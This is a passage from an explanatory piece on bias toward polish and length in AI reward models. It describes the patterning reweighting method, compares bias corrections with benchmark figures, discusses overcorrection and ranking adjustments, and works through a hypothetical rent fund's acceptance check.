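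1. Make small random changes to the trained model to produce many slightly different versions of it.
2. Record each version's loss, a measure of its errors, on every training pair and on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons.
3. Calculate how the loss on each training pair varies with the loss on each of the three sets. If a pair and the hard comparisons tend to get worse together, giving that pair more weight should improve the hard comparisons.
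4. Choose a target. Theirs was (2, −1, −2), which asks for more loss on the easy comparisons and less on the normal and hard ones.
5. Solve for the weights that should produce this change, then retrain.

In symbols, the weight for pair j is

weight = 1 + α(χ⁺ d)ⱼ

where χ is the table of relationships from step 3, χ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse (the nearest thing to an inverse for a table that isn't square), d is the target and α sets the strength. About 5% of the weights came out negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the winner and the loser.

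Asking for worse results on easy comparisons is meant to make the method give up the help that style provides there. Across five training runs, easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, and the average fell slightly, from 66.9% to 66.4%. In a single run that the paper reports separately, easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 74.0% and hard accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.3%.

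The table compares this with other corrections. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split a model's internal activity into many separate features, then switches off ten that respond to markdown. Its row shows the average over six reward models.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRM on GRM | 86.7% → 86.2% | 71.5% → 71.9% | 45.7% → 47.6% | 67.9% → 68.5% |
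| Length penalty on FsfairX | 88.4% → 82.4% | 75.7% → 77.1% | 49.8% → 59.6% | 71.3% → 73.0% |
| SteerRM | 88.1% → 83.0% | 74.2% → 73.1% | 46.2% → 53.5% | 69.5% → 69.9% |
| Patterning | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% | 66.9% → 66.4% |

Whether patterning's trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the more polished option is also the right one in use. If 60% of comparisons are like the easy ones, 20% like the normal ones and 20% like the hard ones, patterning lowers accuracy by about 6 points. If the shares of easy and hard comparisons are reversed, it raises accuracy by about 5 points. A developer who tests only on familiar data, where polish and quality go together, may therefore conclude that patterning did harm. For a public fund, accuracy on the hard comparisons also matters separately from the average, because those are the ones in which someone like Lee has the stronger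 case.

The averages also hid a serious failure on RM-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. These prompts should get a full reply rather than a refusal. Easy accuracy on them fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues suspected that this happened because patterning had given low weights to 2,112 training pairs in which a full reply had beaten a much shorter refusal. When they restored the normal weights, easy accuracy on these prompts recovered to 83.0% and overall hard accuracy stayed at 57.0%. The recovery is good evidence for their explanation, and the hidden failure is a reason to break results down by type of case.

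Patterning takes a lot of computing. Calculating the relationships took about 2,000 hours on high-end AI chips, and each new target requires retraining. The weights can be reused, but they worked much better on other sizes of Gemma than on a Llama model, whose hard accuracy rose by only 2.8 points. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%, but they had also consulted that test when choosing their settings.

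Retraining on counterfactual pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, is usually simpler if the developer already knows which feature to correct.

### When a correction goes too far

Four of the five reward models in *One Bias After Another* were less likely to choose a right answer once it was padded. The largest drop was 25 points, for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The paper attributes this to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers. Removing the padding direction recovered most of the loss in three of the four models, so the models seem to penalise length itself, not just any mistakes the padding introduced.

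A good benchmark score doesn't rule out a bias toward presentation. Skywork-Llama-8B, trained on 26 million curated pairs, scores 97.0% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons and 86.5% on the hard ones, according to figures that Wang and colleagues reproduce. This shows that better data can improve accuracy on hard comparisons without reducing it on easy ones. But the model chose the right maths answer 75.2% of the time when that answer was short and 67.7% when it was padded.

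Crude corrections can overshoot much further. Wang and colleagues weighted training pairs by length alone, which raised hard accuracy to 72.0% but lowered easy accuracy to 46.3% and accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 9.4 points. Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between markdown and plain text from a model's internal activity. In one reward model, easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8%, so its bias toward plain answers was now about as strong as its earlier bias toward formatted ones. A rent fund that overcorrected like this would turn down people in need because their applications were well written.

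Correcting one problem can also create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for length. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The penalty caused both changes, since neither occurred in training without it. This is probably because expressing doubt takes extra words. The size of the effect may be different for larger models or weaker penalties.

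Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction succeeded or instead shifted or worsened the problem, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on the answers the model gives after training, which aren't in the set. None of the 30 published works on corrections that they surveyed reported the evidence needed to confirm success. A developer should therefore train a model on the corrected reward, or use the reward to choose among a model's answers, and then measure accuracy along with features nobody meant to change, such as confidence and flattery.

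### Why adjusting a ranking doesn't repair the model

Public rankings of chatbots sometimes control for style by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(a − b + g(x_A − x_B))

Here a and b are the two chatbots' strengths, x is the amount of a feature such as headings in each answer, and g is the estimated effect of that feature. Suppose chatbots A and B are equally good, but A always uses headings, B never does, and a judge prefers A 60% of the time. If other comparisons show that g is 0.4 for headings, then headings account for A's lead, and the formula gives the two chatbots equal strengths.

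That adjustment may make the ranking fairer, but it doesn't change the judge. If the judge later compares a wrong answer with headings to a right one without, the headings will still count for 0.4. Similarly, if a statistician adjusts the fund's approval rates from last year for polish, the report will be more accurate, but the model will still give Lee a lower score.

Subtracting the estimated effect from each new score does change decisions, but the estimate is an average, and the model's preference may vary from case to case. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that estimates how reward changes with length and subtracts the result. Across all prompts in a set of chat questions, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But the choice is always among answers to one prompt, so the comparison within a prompt is the one that matters. Among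 answers to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models now gave lower rewards to longer answers, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before the correction.

A correlation between length and reward can even lead to the wrong correction. On RewardBench 2, the four newer models in *One Bias After Another* tended to give longer answers higher rewards, but they penalised padding in maths. Someone who saw only the correlation would lower the rewards for longer answers, which would increase the penalty on padded maths answers.

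### An acceptance check for the rent fund

Suppose the fund now scores extracted facts instead of statements and wants to know whether the new system is fit for use. It sets pass thresholds before seeing any results and tests the system on applications that were not used to design it. A good estimate from a small test could be luck, so the fund calculates a 95% confidence limit on the unfavourable side of each estimate and requires that limit to meet the threshold. All figures in this example are invented.

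| Check | Requirement | Estimate | 95% confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate minus noise floor | At most 5 points | 7.5% − 6.0% = 1.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Stronger case scores higher when the weaker one is polished | At least 90% | 188 of 200, or 94% | 91% |
| Stronger case scores higher when it is the polished one | At least 90% | 190 of 200, or 95% | 92% |
| Net approvals lost by less fluent writers | At most 5 points | (22 − 16) / 400 = 1.5 points | 4.0 points |
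| Retest | Within three months | Date set | Not applicable |

The fund set the limit on flips at 5 points because it receives 200 applications a month and keeps enough money in reserve to reverse ten decisions, or 5%, on appeal. The test uses 1,000 past applications. With only 200 and the same rates, the confidence limit would be 5.6 points and the system would fail. A noisier system would pass this check more easily because the check subtracts the noise floor, so the fund also requires the floor to be no higher than the old system's 8%. The rewritten versions should vary layout and tone as well as polish, in case the correction has made the system respond to another feature instead.

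The system must get 90% of the pairs with a known stronger case right, because the fund's caseworkers do that well when they see only the facts, and the fund doesn't want to replace them with something worse. *One Bias After Another* allowed accuracy to fall by up to 5 points, because the five best reward models on RewardBench 2 differ by about that much. That limit is reasonable for a developer comparing reward models, but it doesn't help a fund decide how many misjudged tenants are acceptable. The system has to reach 90% whichever case is polished, because an overcorrected system could do well when the weaker case is polished and badly when the stronger one is.

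The fourth check uses 400 real statements by people who write in a second language or find writing difficult. Editors make each one fluent without changing the facts, and the system scores both versions. In 22 cases only the fluent version is approved, and in 16 only the original is. Ideally nobody would lose money because of their writing, but a test of this size can't prove that the penalty is zero, so the check sets a limit of 5 percentage points. A system with no penalty would pass about 94% of the time, and one with a true 5-point penalty would pass about 5% of the time.

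The retest date depends on how many people a returning fault could harm. About 60 of the fund's monthly applicants are less fluent writers. If the old 13-point penalty came back the day after the test, about eight of them would lose their money each month, or about 23 people in three months and 94 in a year. The fund should retest at once if anyone changes the model, the prompt or the form, or if the average statement becomes 20% longer or shorter, which in this example is more than it varied in any month of the previous year. If the system fails any check, caseworkers should decide the applications until it passes.
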